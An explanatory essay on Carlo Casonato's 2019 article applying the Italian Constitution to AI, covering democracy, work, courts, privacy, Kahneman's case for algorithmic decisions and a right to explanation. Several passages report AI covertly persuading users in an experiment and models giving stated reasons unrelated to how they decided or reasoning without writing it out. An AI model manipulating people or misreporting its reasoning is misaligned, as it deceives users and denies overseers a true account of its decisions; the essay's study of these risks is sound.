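# Carlo Casonato's "Costituzione e intelligenza artificiale: un'agenda per il prossimo futuro" (2019)

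## What is the essay, and what was it written to do?

*Costituzione e intelligenza artificiale: un'agenda per il prossimo futuro* ("Constitution and artificial intelligence: an agenda for the near future", 2019) is a fifteen-page essay by the Italian constitutional lawyer Carlo Casonato. It works out what the principles of the Italian Constitution, in force since 1948, require of artificial intelligence (AI), covering democracy, work, equality, health, justice and privacy in turn. Casonato concludes that machines should assist, not replace, the people who make important decisions, and he proposes three rights to secure this. He calls his goal "constitutionally oriented" AI, meaning AI developed and used in line with the Constitution's principles.

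### The author and the occasion

Casonato holds the chair of comparative constitutional law at Trento. According to the University of Trento, he has more than 160 publications and is the founder and chief editor of *BioLaw Journal*, where the essay appeared. In 2019 he also sat on the National Bioethics Committee, which advises the Italian government on ethical questions in medicine and biology. The committee's membership list (Italian Committee for Bioethics, 2018) also includes philosophers, physicians, a former health minister and the Chief Rabbi of Rome. He came to AI from the law of medicine, and many of his examples concern doctors and patients.

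Casonato's field is biolaw (*biodiritto* in Italian), the study of how law deals with the life sciences and the technologies that affect human life. Casonato (2025), writing in *BioLaw Journal* about its first ten years, traces the journal to a research project that his university funded in 2002. The first issue came out in October 2014. The essay predates the journal's separate section on AI, which began with the first issue of 2020.

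*BioLaw Journal* published the essay on 19 December 2019, on pages 711 to 725 of Special Issue 2/2019. The issue, *Costituzione e Biodiritto* (2019), is a collection on the Constitution and biolaw, though people sometimes wrongly describe it as an issue on AI and law. Casonato edited it with Lucia Busatta, Simone Penasa and Marta Tomasi. The editorial by Casonato, Busatta and colleagues (2019) presents the collection as a tribute to the Constitution after seventy years in force. The first part covers principles such as dignity and equality, the second covers the "drivers" that put them into practice (courts, legislators, the European Union), and the third covers the "places" where they apply. AI is the last of these places, after animals and neuroscience.

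The editors asked each contributor to trace a topic's history over the Constitution's seventy years, then look ahead and show how the Constitution could help with what was coming. Contributors writing on abortion or compulsory vaccination had decades of law to recount. Casonato had very little on AI, and he cites no Constitutional Court judgment on it. This largely explains the word "agenda" in the title, since the essay lists work for lawyers and legislators to take up.

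He had also written on the subject twice that year. In February, his six-page overview *Potenzialità e sfide dell'intelligenza artificiale* (Casonato, 2019) closed the papers of a conference in Parma. His main worry there is the power of a handful of companies, which hold more data than anyone could have handled before AI and get more with every app people download. Constitutionalism, the tradition of limiting power to protect rights, has already limited kings, judges and parliaments, and Casonato wants it to limit these companies next. The overview includes the distinction between assisting and replacing people, but only one of the three rights, the right to a decision in which a human takes part.

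The longer version, Casonato's *Intelligenza artificiale e diritto costituzionale* (2019), appeared in May and runs to thirty pages in the journal *Diritto pubblico comparato ed europeo*. In its abstract, Casonato lists his subjects as big data, privacy and consent, profiling, pluralism and equality. He calls the main issue the "decision paradigm", meaning whether a machine alone may decide about a person. According to two footnotes in the December essay, it condenses the May article, with some updates to the part on automated decisions, so some of its one-sentence arguments are summaries.

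The essay later appeared in Consulta OnLine's *Liber amicorum per Pasquale Costanzo*, a collection in honour of the constitutional lawyer who founded and directed that online law review (Consulta OnLine, 2025). The first note in this version refers back to *BioLaw Journal*. The collection's index lists the essay alongside papers on robot judges, fake news and the regulation of algorithms, and it fits more obviously there than in an issue on biolaw.

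### How a text of 1948 can govern a technology its authors did not know

Casonato opens his abstract by asking in what sense the Constitution can have anything to do with AI, since not even the Turing test existed when the assembly wrote it. Alan Turing published the test in 1950. A machine passes if a person conversing with it cannot tell it from a human being.

The Italian Constitution can be applied to new technologies because much of its first part consists of general commitments that mention no technology. Article 32, for instance, protects health and rules out compulsory treatment unless a statute requires it, but does not mention ventilators or feeding tubes. A lawyer applying it to a ventilator asks what interest the commitment protects, and then whether the new practice serves or damages that interest. Parliament can give the result legal force by passing a statute that puts the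 principle into practice, and the Constitutional Court can do so by striking down a statute that conflicts with it.

Italy has done this many times in medicine, as the editorial's examples show. The Constitution doesn't name informed consent, the rule that a doctor needs the patient's agreement. Lawyers and judges developed it by reading Article 32 together with Article 2, on inviolable rights, and Article 13, on personal liberty. Parliament didn't pass a full statute on it until 2017. The Constitutional Court narrowed the criminal ban on abortion in 1975, and did something similar with the ban on assisting a suicide in 2018 and 2019. Casonato and colleagues compare the Constitution to a picklock in decisions like these. Parliament has used the same principles more quietly, as when it created the national health service in 1978.

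Casonato relies on this record in a single sentence, where he argues that the principles have adapted in many other fields and so can adapt here. This is convincing as far as it goes, but the medical cases involved statutes the Court could review, which AI in 2019 mostly lacked. Abortion and assisted suicide were crimes under the penal code, so a judge trying a defendant could refer the question to the Court. The Court reviews laws, but much of what worries Casonato is the conduct of private companies that no specific law covered. So Parliament probably has to act before the principles can be applied to AI.

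Casonato (2017), in *21st Century BioLaw*, had already given part of a reply by arguing that constitutional limits must reach every form of power, "social, economic or precisely scientific". The February overview applies this idea to whoever controls the data. It establishes who should be under control, but not who could bring a claim against a company, in which court, or under which article.

### AI, profiling, the black box and the GDPR

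Casonato reports that some authors have counted about a hundred definitions of AI. He uses the one published in April 2019 by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a panel appointed by the European Commission. In his summary, AI systems show intelligent behaviour by analysing their environment and taking actions, with some degree of autonomy, to reach specific goals. In the group's longer version, which he gives in a footnote, people design the system and give it a complex goal. The system then collects data about its surroundings, interprets them, reasons about the result and picks the best action for the goal. It may follow symbolic rules or learn a numeric model from data.

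Casonato admits that this definition is generic but finds it good enough for a lawyer's purposes. It includes programs that follow written rules, whose steps a patient person can check, although the opacity that troubles him most is found in systems that learn. He also separates "weak" AI, which performs one task very accurately, from "strong" AI, which some people expect to do everything a human being can do at least as well. In 2019 he thought strong AI was a long way off, so all his examples are of weak AI.

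Profiling is the automated analysis of personal data to infer a person's traits, preferences or likely behaviour. The data come from ordinary activities such as searching the web, paying by card, dealing with public offices or switching on a television. Each item reveals little, but a system that combines them can estimate someone's health, income, sexual orientation, creditworthiness or propensity to commit crimes. Casonato wavers on how well this works. In his pages on democracy, he describes profiling as extremely deep but not always equally accurate; six pages later, under privacy, he says it has become very accurate. The difference matters because an accurate profile intrudes on a person's privacy, whereas someone with an inaccurate profile may be refused a loan or a job because of false information.

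Casonato uses "black box" to mean a system whose output is known but whose reasoning nobody can follow, not even its programmers. The problem arises mainly with machine learning, particularly deep learning, which uses large neural networks. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical values in the network, and every output depends on many of them at once. An engineer can print out all the values and still be unable to tell rejected applicants why they were rejected. For a constitutional lawyer, this is a serious problem because a person who cannot learn the reasons for a decision has little basis for contesting it.

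The last of the essay's working terms is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 law on personal data, which was the closest thing to an AI law when Casonato was writing. He argues that it still makes informed consent the cornerstone of data protection, and that consent has become ineffective because people click "accept" without reading. He slightly overstates the role of consent, which is one of six grounds on which the GDPR allows an organisation to process data. Companies often rely on the others.

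The half he values is Article 22, which gives people a right not to have software alone, including profiling software, decide about them if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble to the regulation gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human involvement. The right does not apply when the automated decision is necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. The December essay quotes the first and third of these exceptions but omits a safeguard that applies to both, which makes Article 22 look somewhat weaker than it is. The organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Casonato had quoted this safeguard in a footnote in February.

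### A middle way, and what stands in it

Casonato says in his first section that he will take a middle way between the catastrophists and the enthusiasts. Almost anyone would agree with a position this general. He gives it specific content at the end, where he brings together three articles of the Constitution.

The Republic promotes scientific and technical research under Article 9, and science is free under Article 33. Private enterprise is also free under Article 41, but it may not conflict with social utility or harm safety, liberty or human dignity, and the state may direct public and private economic activity towards social ends. (Parliament added health and the environment to the list of protected interests in 2022.) Together, the three articles encourage research and set conditions on its commercial use. A university that studies facial recognition is covered by Articles 9 and 33,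 while a company that sells it to shops has to meet the conditions in Article 41.

This arrangement explains why Casonato does not regard regulation as hostile to science. It fits AI less well than, say, genetics in a public laboratory, because private companies do much of the AI research. Casonato does not resolve whether a company training a new model is engaged in free science or private enterprise. Article 41 gives Parliament a clear basis for limiting what AI companies do, but the terms "social utility" and "dignity" are so broad that Parliament is left to make nearly all the choices about those limits.

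Casonato is firmer about timing. He argues that law must set principles and rules "by design", so that a system respects them from the start of its development, rather than chase the applications of AI one after another. He had already warned in a 2017 article that legislation takes so long, and the life sciences change so fast, that the law risks always being late. There he proposed law that is open to science and ethics, regularly updated, and attentive to differences between cases. A footnote in the February overview extends this proposal to AI.

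Casonato uses "by design" in two senses without separating them. It can mean passing rules before the products exist, or having developers build safeguards into the software. Article 25 of the GDPR already required data protection by design in the second sense, but the essay does not cite it or explain how a programmer would translate dignity into a specification. The first sense runs into the problem from 2017 again, because rules that come before the technology have to be general, or they will be out of date when it arrives.

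Casonato closes with four difficulties, for which he offers no remedy. First, states must regulate sectors that private parties dominate, which would test how effective Article 41 is. Second, they must act globally, because data in the cloud move from country to country, and national and even international rules will not be enough. This is awkward for an essay on the Italian Constitution, since the Italian Parliament can regulate a company's business in Italy but little beyond it. Third, people who may want quite different things from AI need to agree broadly on a new generation of principles, rights and duties. Fourth, the public, beginning with the young, must learn what AI can do and what its risks are. Italy can start on this alone, and in his pages on work Casonato already asks for changes to what schools and universities teach.

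## What problems does it find when it applies the Constitution to AI?

Casonato goes through the Constitution roughly in order, starting with Article 1. He writes for lawyers who know the articles and mostly cites them by number, so this section adds their content.

### Democracy and the vote

Article 1 declares Italy a democratic republic in which sovereignty belongs to the people, and Article 48 makes the vote personal, equal, free and secret. Casonato's worry about both begins with the volume of data, which forecasters expected to reach 44 zettabytes (44 × 10²¹ bytes) in 2020. People cannot make sense of that much data without AI, which a few very powerful companies use to profile people and sell them things. He thinks the same technique is now used, mostly on social media, to send people political news that matches the preferences they have already shown. Some of this news is true, but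 more and more of it is fabricated for the purpose.

He sees four problems for democracy in this:

1. People don't realise that they are seeing a narrow selection, and they trust the network to be neutral and complete.
2. They can hardly check what they read, partly because the AI behind it is a black box.
3. Sources of information stop competing with one another, which weakens the "marketplace of ideas" that elections and political accountability need.
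4. Sovereignty still belongs to the people on paper, but whoever can move enough votes to change a result exercises it in substance.

He adds that the vote protected by Article 48 also becomes less free and less secret, presumably because a good profile reveals how someone is likely to vote. He borrows the term "bubble democracy" for the overall result, in which citizens live in closed social networks, come to think their own ideas are the only plausible ones, and grow more polarised and radical.

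The loss of sovereignty doesn't follow from filter bubbles as easily as Casonato suggests. A feed that repeats what people already believe may harden their beliefs, but it gives them no reason to switch parties. It could still change an election result by getting some people to vote and others to stay home, though he doesn't make that argument.

His example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that profiled voters with data taken from Facebook. He writes of its "probable influence" on the 2016 US presidential election and on Brexit. In October 2020 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (2020), reported to Parliament on a three-year investigation. It found that the company had taken no part in the Brexit campaign beyond some early enquiries about the membership data of UKIP, a party that wanted to leave the EU. The company's Facebook data covered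 about 30 million registered voters in the United States, so it could not have helped in the Brexit campaign.

The American half of the example is unproven. The ICO suspected that campaigners had used some of the data in 2016, but it could not establish which data, if any, went into a particular campaign. The company had mostly used ordinary, freely available software. Its predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data had trained the models, and its staff doubted what its leaders claimed in public. The investigators studied how the company handled data and did not measure whether its advertisements changed votes.

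The privacy violation, however, is well documented. About 300,000 people used the app that collected the data, and it reached up to 87 million people through their lists of friends. Casonato notes in a footnote that 57 people in Italy installed the app, which took the data of another 214,077.

The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) are a better test of whether AI can sway voters. AI models and several groups of people tried to change participants' minds about British policy issues. The models moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did. Most of this advantage seems to come from how much the models wrote. A model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. Participants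 could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, which supports what Casonato says about the difficulty of checking. But among participants the researchers questioned again five to ten months later, the effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Those participants had agreed to a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Casonato fears influence that people don't notice, and Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) come closer to testing that in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, some of their 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their opinions moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

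Tailoring messages to individuals may not add much persuasive power either. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that customised AI messages were not much more persuasive than one generic message, which is a problem for an argument that starts from profiling.

AI is persuasive, but mainly when people knowingly talk to it. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found it more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. American campaigns have started to send voters AI-written texts, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Tadepalli (2026) looked for large effects outside research settings in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and found no evidence of any.

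It is also not obvious that open persuasion violates the Constitution. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A voter who changes her mind after hearing reasons still votes freely under Article 48, unless the reasons were false and she could not have known.

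None of these experiments tests the bubbles, since the researchers asked whether AI could change people's views, not what happens when a feed confirms them. The best recent support for Casonato's point about sovereignty is probably Hackenburg and colleagues' remark that, even if every campaign had equal access to persuasive AI, the companies that build the models could decide which positions the models will argue for.

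Casonato names no benefit of AI for democracy, and he says little about what the state should do. He says Article 1 can be the basis for trying to prevent the uncontrolled use of AI in disinformation and propaganda. He doesn't say what a law to do this would prohibit, and he doesn't mention Article 21, which protects free expression and would be the first ground for objecting to such a law.

### Work

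Article 1 also founds the Republic on work. Article 4 recognises a right to work and requires the Republic to promote the conditions that make it effective, and Article 35 makes the Republic responsible for training workers.

Casonato takes many of his forecasts from the McKinsey Global Institute's *Notes from the AI frontier*, a 2018 simulation of how AI might affect the world economy. He reports that, according to most research, AI will at first destroy more jobs than it creates, especially repetitive, boring or dangerous ones. New occupations will appear, but not quickly. Within ten years, he writes, repetitive work that needs few digital skills will fall from 40 to 30 per cent of demand, while highly technological work will rise from 40 to 50 per cent, and pay will move the same way. He also expects many existing jobs, from medicine to farming, to become faster and more precise.

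Countries that invest heavily in AI could gain an extra 20 to 25 per cent in economic growth. In Casonato's account, countries that don't will lose this for good, and perhaps more. He calls the result an "AI divide", which also separates companies and groups of workers. Bughin, a director of the McKinsey institute, and van Zeebroeck give a milder version, in which leading countries gain 20 to 25 per cent and emerging economies still gain 5 to 15 per cent. A World Economic Forum article (2018) on the same divides even suggests that they can be healthy, because resources move to better-performing companies. This is little comfort under a constitution founded on work, since workers whose employer has closed don't necessarily get jobs at the companies that grew.

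All these numbers are simulated projections, and Casonato repeats them with more confidence than they deserve. According to Robotics and Automation News (2025), McKinsey now estimates that existing technology could in theory automate more than half of all US work hours, but stresses that this is "not a forecast of job losses". Because the estimate measures only how much work machines could do, it can't confirm the job losses Casonato expected.

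Casonato insists that the state must start very soon to add AI to school and university courses, update vocational training under Article 35, and make the labour market more balanced. But he also says that change will be too fast for unskilled workers to be retrained for highly skilled jobs, which he considers practically impossible. If he is right, education will help these workers less than it helps their children. He doesn't cite Article 38, which entitles these workers to adequate support when they lose a job through no fault of their own.

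### Equality in health care and the courts

Article 3 makes citizens equal before the law and requires the Republic to remove the economic and social obstacles to their equality. Casonato thinks AI could reduce unequal treatment or hide it, and he looks at health (Article 32) and justice (Articles 25 and 111).

In health care, a system that compares thousands of cases at once can suggest a diagnosis quickly, so patients get through the emergency department sooner. Surgical robots make very complicated operations more precise and less invasive. Other systems can help elderly people, autistic children and people with disabilities. A robot doctor would never tire and would treat everyone alike. Casonato objects that it would treat everyone with the same detachment, whereas Italy's 2017 statute on informed consent describes the relationship between doctor and patient as one of care and trust.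 This objection counts against replacing the doctor with a machine, but it has little force against software that reads a scan and leaves the conversation to the doctor.

As evidence that AI can benefit justice, Casonato cites *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The researchers took about 758,000 cases from 2008 to 2013 and trained an algorithm to predict what defendants would do if released. They then simulated a policy of jailing those with the highest predicted risk.

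The comparison with real judges is difficult because the records show what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done. The researchers mainly got around this by using the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. A lenient judge releases many people whom a strict judge would have jailed, and their behaviour suggests what the strict judge's prisoners would have done.

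Casonato gives Kleinberg and colleagues' results twice, and the two versions conflict. In his main text, the algorithm could have freed 25 per cent more suspects without more crime, or cut crime by over 40 per cent with the same number of releases. His footnote correctly reverses the figures. The study found that the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in the jailing rate, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. It could have done this while reducing racial disparities. The correct figures suit a constitutional lawyer better, since the larger gain is in personal liberty, which Article 13 protects.

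The headline figures for "crime" measure missed court dates and not, for example, robberies, because New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court.

Casonato contrasts this study with research showing that skin colour had influenced some algorithms' estimates of how dangerous defendants were. In a footnote he refers to COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on its use in a Florida county and found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have received a higher-risk score.

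COMPAS also does badly on accuracy, which the essay doesn't mention. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, found it no more accurate or fair than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A simple formula using only two pieces of information did almost as well. The results for the bail algorithm and COMPAS therefore apply only to those programs, and a court would have to test the particular program it meant to use.

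Casonato's firmest constitutional claim concerns the black box problem. Article 111 of the Constitution requires judges to give reasons for their decisions. If nobody can reconstruct how a machine reached a result, nobody can state the reasons for it, so he concludes that any system of automated justice would be substantially unconstitutional. Doctors have no such constitutional duty, but he doubts that medicine can be legitimate if it relies on calculations that no one understands or controls.

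The argument works against an opaque system that decides alone, but not against every automated system, because a program that applies written rules can list the rules it applied. *Psychological AI* reports that COMPAS uses more than 130 undisclosed variables, and that outsiders can't even tell what kind of formula combines them, because the company keeps it secret. A legislator can end that kind of opacity by ordering disclosure, but disclosure alone won't make a large neural network understandable. Language models add a problem that hardly existed in 2019: they can write a fluent judgment whose stated reasons may have little to do with how they reached the result. Lawyers would have to decide whether Article 111 requires the real reasons or only adequate ones.

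Casonato then makes the opposite argument, that a correctly programmed machine might, paradoxically, be the perfect "natural" judge. Under Article 25, no one may be taken away from the natural judge, the one the law has designated in advance. Article 111 requires a neutral and impartial judge and a trial of reasonable length. Such a machine would have no stake in the case, would be the same for everyone, and would be quick. Human judges fall short of this. Mullainathan, who also worked on the bail study, writes that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that a single judge varies from day to day.

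Casonato mostly asks questions about machine judges. Is an activity that works by probabilities still judging? What use would an appeal be, and would it go to a more powerful computer or to an all-human panel? These are good questions, but he could have been more direct. A perfectly consistent machine can still be biased in every case, so consistency isn't the same as impartiality. Article 102 gives the judicial function to magistrates, which looks like a simpler obstacle to a machine judge than any he names.

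As a response to such risks, he cites a French law of March 2019, which he describes as banning tools for predictive justice. But the provision he quotes only forbids using the identity of judges and registry staff to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. That would cover research like *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, which predicts whether judges will vote conservative partly from the precedents and phrases they use. It would not cover a program that predicts a ruling from the facts of the case without naming a judge, as in *A model for predicting court decisions on child custody*. Nor does the rule, which protects judges from being profiled, help a defendant who faces a risk score.

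### Privacy and the limits of consent

Casonato calls the threat to privacy the risk of AI par excellence. He treats privacy as a constitutional right but cites no article for it, and the Constitution doesn't name it. The danger is that someone's profile will later be used in a mortgage application, a job interview or an assessment of how dangerous they are.

The law originally relied on informed consent to protect people's private lives. Casonato calls online consent "knowingly uninformed" because people agree without the necessary information and know that they are doing so. This is worse than no protection, because by clicking they give companies permission to intrude on the private lives that consent was supposed to protect. Casonato knows consent from medicine, where it works better because a patient usually faces one serious decision and can question a doctor, while a phone user meets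 new terms with every app and has nobody to ask.

Casonato proposes to support individual consent with guarantees from the state, without open paternalism. The state could hold companies that manage data to the conditions in Article 41, whatever their users have accepted. This is one of his better ideas, because protection would no longer depend on millions of people reading contracts. He doesn't give an example of a practice that this would forbid. The one measure he mentions in these pages is San Francisco's 2019 ban on facial recognition, which applies to the police and other city departments. Article 41 is about economic activity and would not obviously apply to the police.

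A constitutional law of February 2022 added health and the environment to Article 41 and allowed the state to direct economic activity towards environmental ends. Italy now has a more explicit basis for acting against a company whose medical software injures patients. The state could also use the article to limit how much electricity and water data centres consume, an effect of AI that the essay leaves out.

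The same law added the environment, biodiversity and ecosystems to Article 9, "also in the interest of future generations". This gives a clearer constitutional basis to one of two examples that Casonato mentions briefly, farmers who use drones and data analysis to treat individual plants and so need fewer pesticides. In 2019 he had to base it on a paragraph that protected the "landscape". His other example is the armed drone that finds its target by facial recognition, which he thinks could conflict with Article 11, where Italy repudiates war as an instrument of aggression.

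## Why should machines assist and not replace people, and which rights follow?

Casonato's central question is whether a machine may replace a person who makes decisions about other people. He argues against Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics and who thought it should, wherever possible.

### Kahneman's case for replacement

Casonato quotes Kahneman's claim, from a single line on a think tank's website, that AI will choose better for individuals because it is free of noise. Casonato explains noise as the influence of our personal history, our affections and the people we trust. He also attributes to Kahneman the view that people decide illogically and only afterwards invent reasonable-sounding arguments.

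Kahneman (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*, uses "noise" in a more specific sense, to mean that people give different answers when shown the same thing twice. Bias, by contrast, is error in one direction. Kahneman thinks noise accounts for most human mistakes. His best evidence concerns clinicians who make many predictions. Researchers write a simple equation to predict each clinician's judgments, not the outcomes. The equation still predicts the outcomes better than the clinician does, presumably because it applies the clinician's own rule the same way every time. Kahneman concludes that we should "replace humans by algorithms whenever possible", and otherwise make people work more like algorithms.

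Relihan, reporting a 2018 conversation with Kahneman for MIT Sloan, gives the example of fifty insurance underwriters, who would probably all handle the same task differently. Loan officers presumably vary too, so an applicant's chances depend partly on which officer handles the application. Casonato doesn't discuss this variation, though it ought to trouble a constitutional lawyer because Article 3 guarantees equal treatment.

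Kahneman's argument applies better to a scoring formula than to today's chatbots. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and a small change in the question can change the answer.

### The technical objections

Casonato replies first with three technical objections.

One reason is that machines are unbeatable at some tasks but nowhere near the full range of human abilities, and that they make mistakes any person would notice. The claim about range is now largely out of date, at least for intellectual work. A single general-purpose model can hold a conversation, write software and explain a research paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by AI, many of them on problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. The claim about obvious mistakes has held up better. AI agents that use websites still "hallucinate" parts of web pages, a failure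 examined in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026).

But a machine's narrowness is not a good reason to keep it from doing a narrow job. Scoring a loan application is one task, as was predicting which New York defendants would miss court, and neither requires software that can also comfort a patient.

Casonato next objects that algorithms are no more neutral than people, because people choose the algorithm and the examples that train it. This is true, but it doesn't answer Kahneman's argument, which was about noise rather than bias. Casonato could have replied that consistency makes bias harder to escape. Someone refused by one prejudiced loan officer can try another, but if every bank uses the same prejudiced software, they will all refuse.

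Mathematics now provides a counterexample to the last objection, that nobody can check a black box's steps because nobody can follow them. A computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean, so we can know that a result is right without understanding the proof or knowing how the model found it. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse*, a day after OpenAI's release, that people had understood almost none of the proofs, although some came with a version in Lean. In November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

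A loan decision can't be checked the way a proof assistant like Lean checks a proof, because nobody can state formally what it means for a particular applicant to deserve credit. If the bank refuses her, nobody learns whether she would have repaid. The bank can measure how accurate its software is across thousands of borrowers, but she can't learn from this whether it was right about her.

### What researchers can now explain

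Casonato concedes that progress may remove all three obstacles: strong AI may arrive, AI may come to control its own programming, and researchers may learn to explain machine learning. So far, researchers can explain machine learning only in part.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Researchers have identified "circuits", parts of a network that carry out a recognisable procedure such as copying. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a way to find internal patterns that each correspond to a word. Researchers can use this method to read some of the concepts that a Claude model is using but hasn't written down.

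This is impressive, but it is still far from explaining the reasons for a decision. Most successful explanations still come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, as *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* notes. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), current methods explain only part of what happens, and only for relatively simple processes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that even when researchers find a mechanism, it may be one of several that produce the same behaviour.

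Two leading research teams have also lowered their ambitions. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from reverse-engineering models to more practical problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* a similar change at Anthropic, which had long aimed to fully understand its models' mechanisms.

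Asking the model for its reasons is no substitute. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier experiments which found that a model's written reasoning is often a rationalisation after the fact. Casonato cites Kahneman for the same point about people. Newer models also write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

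The black box objection still holds for large neural networks, but not for Kahneman's simple equation. Casonato cites an article in which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urges people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. Her advice weakens his objection to replacing people, because a bank that followed it could automate its decisions and still explain them.

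### Creativity, consciousness and empathy

Casonato also makes a philosophical argument in case the technical objections fail. He lists qualities that, according to scientists, no machine will ever replace: imagination (the physicist Peter Higgs), creative processes (the physicist Marc Mézard), consciousness (the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi), and inspiration, empathy and emotion (the physicist Roberto Cingolani). He adds doubt, curiosity and awareness of one's own ignorance. He names the scientists in a footnote but doesn't give their arguments.

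The claim about creativity now looks wrong, at least in mathematics, where people would readily call two of OpenAI's results creative if a person had produced them. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, told Aaronson, her husband, that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". She had expected a proof to use a more natural construction, and still thinks such a proof may exist. The other result answered a question that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected.

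A defender of Casonato could say that people still chose the problems. Moshkovitz imagines a future in which people come up with creative ideas and AI checks them and carries them out, which is close to the division of labour Casonato wants. But this is a hope about how people will use AI, and it doesn't show that machines lack creativity.

Whether machines are conscious is harder to settle. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Anthropic's announcement, found that language models have a small set of internal representations they can report on, control and reason with. In people, this is called access consciousness. The researchers take no position on whether models have any subjective experience. The finding probably wouldn't persuade Tononi that models are conscious, because his integrated information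 theory ties consciousness to a system's physical structure, whatever functions it performs.

Kahneman expected robots to become far better than people at predicting emotions, and imagined that many old people would rather be looked after by a friendly robot than by their own children. He may be right, but Casonato presumably uses "empathy" to mean caring that someone is afraid, not just recognising it.

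The bigger problem is that Casonato never explains why these qualities matter for the decisions he discusses. A loan officer doesn't need to be creative. Empathy matters more, particularly for doctors, but a tired, overworked official may not show much of it.

### Which reasons survive

Casonato concludes that people and machines should collaborate, each doing the tasks that suit them best. In court, for example, AI could gather evidence faster, make the case file more complete and make the law more certain. This is sensible, but adopting it as a principle concedes nearly all of Kahneman's position. If the better performer should do each task, people will lose tasks as machines improve.

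To justify keeping people in charge, Casonato needs reasons that don't depend on whether people or machines perform better. He gives some later, among the grounds for his three rights.

Responsibility is the best reason for machines to assist people and not replace them. Article 28 of the Constitution makes public officials directly responsible for acts that violate rights, and nobody can sue or discipline a program. The law could instead hold the organisation liable for everything its software does, so responsibility doesn't require a person in every decision. But besides compensation from a company's insurer, an injured patient wants someone who had to consider her case and must now answer for it.

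The argument from legitimacy is that power over others needs a justification they can understand. Casonato (2023), in *Unlocking the Synergy*, asks how an official could refuse a licence, or a doctor present a diagnosis, without being able to explain why. This argument, like the black box objection, has little force against a formula that people can read.

The argument from dignity is the least developed. Casonato quotes a UNESCO report on robotics that says dignity belongs to human beings and not to machines. Few people would disagree, but it doesn't follow that a machine's decision offends the dignity of the person it concerns. A stronger version would be that people deserve to have someone listen to them before a decision changes their lives.

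### The right to an explanation

Suppose a self-employed baker applies on a bank's website for a €20,000 loan to replace her oven. The software rejects her application within seconds. Two years ago she missed two payments on another loan because she was in hospital.

Under Casonato's first right, she could ask how the machine reached its result. The bank would have to explain the logic behind the decision in terms she can understand, not in a technical account that few people could follow. Article 111 already requires judges to give reasons, and Article 3 of Law 241 of 1990, Italy's general law on administrative procedure, requires the same of public offices. Casonato would extend the duty to every decision, public or private, that can affect a person's legal position.

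Extending the right to private decisions is bold, because private parties don't ordinarily have to explain their decisions. One exception is that an Italian employer must give reasons for a dismissal, but a bank is normally free to choose its borrowers. If the right applied only to AI, the baker could demand reasons if software rejected her but not if a branch manager turned her down on a hunch. One could defend the difference because software repeats the same mistake for thousands of people. Casonato doesn't make this argument, and Article 111 doesn't support it, because it concerns courts. Article 41, on private enterprise, would be a better basis.

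His wording may also exclude the baker. She had no right to a loan, so the refusal arguably leaves her legal position unchanged. The GDPR avoids this problem by also covering decisions that affect someone in a "similarly significant" way.

Casonato argues that technical difficulty shouldn't block a right this important, though some people consider it technically impossible to honour. He adds that researchers are working both on explaining machine learning and on more transparent alternatives. For loans he is probably right. A bank can use a scorecard that gives points for income, existing debts and past payments, and tell the baker that her missed payments lost her the loan. In medicine, honouring the right may mean giving up more accuracy, if the system that reads scans best is one that nobody can explain.

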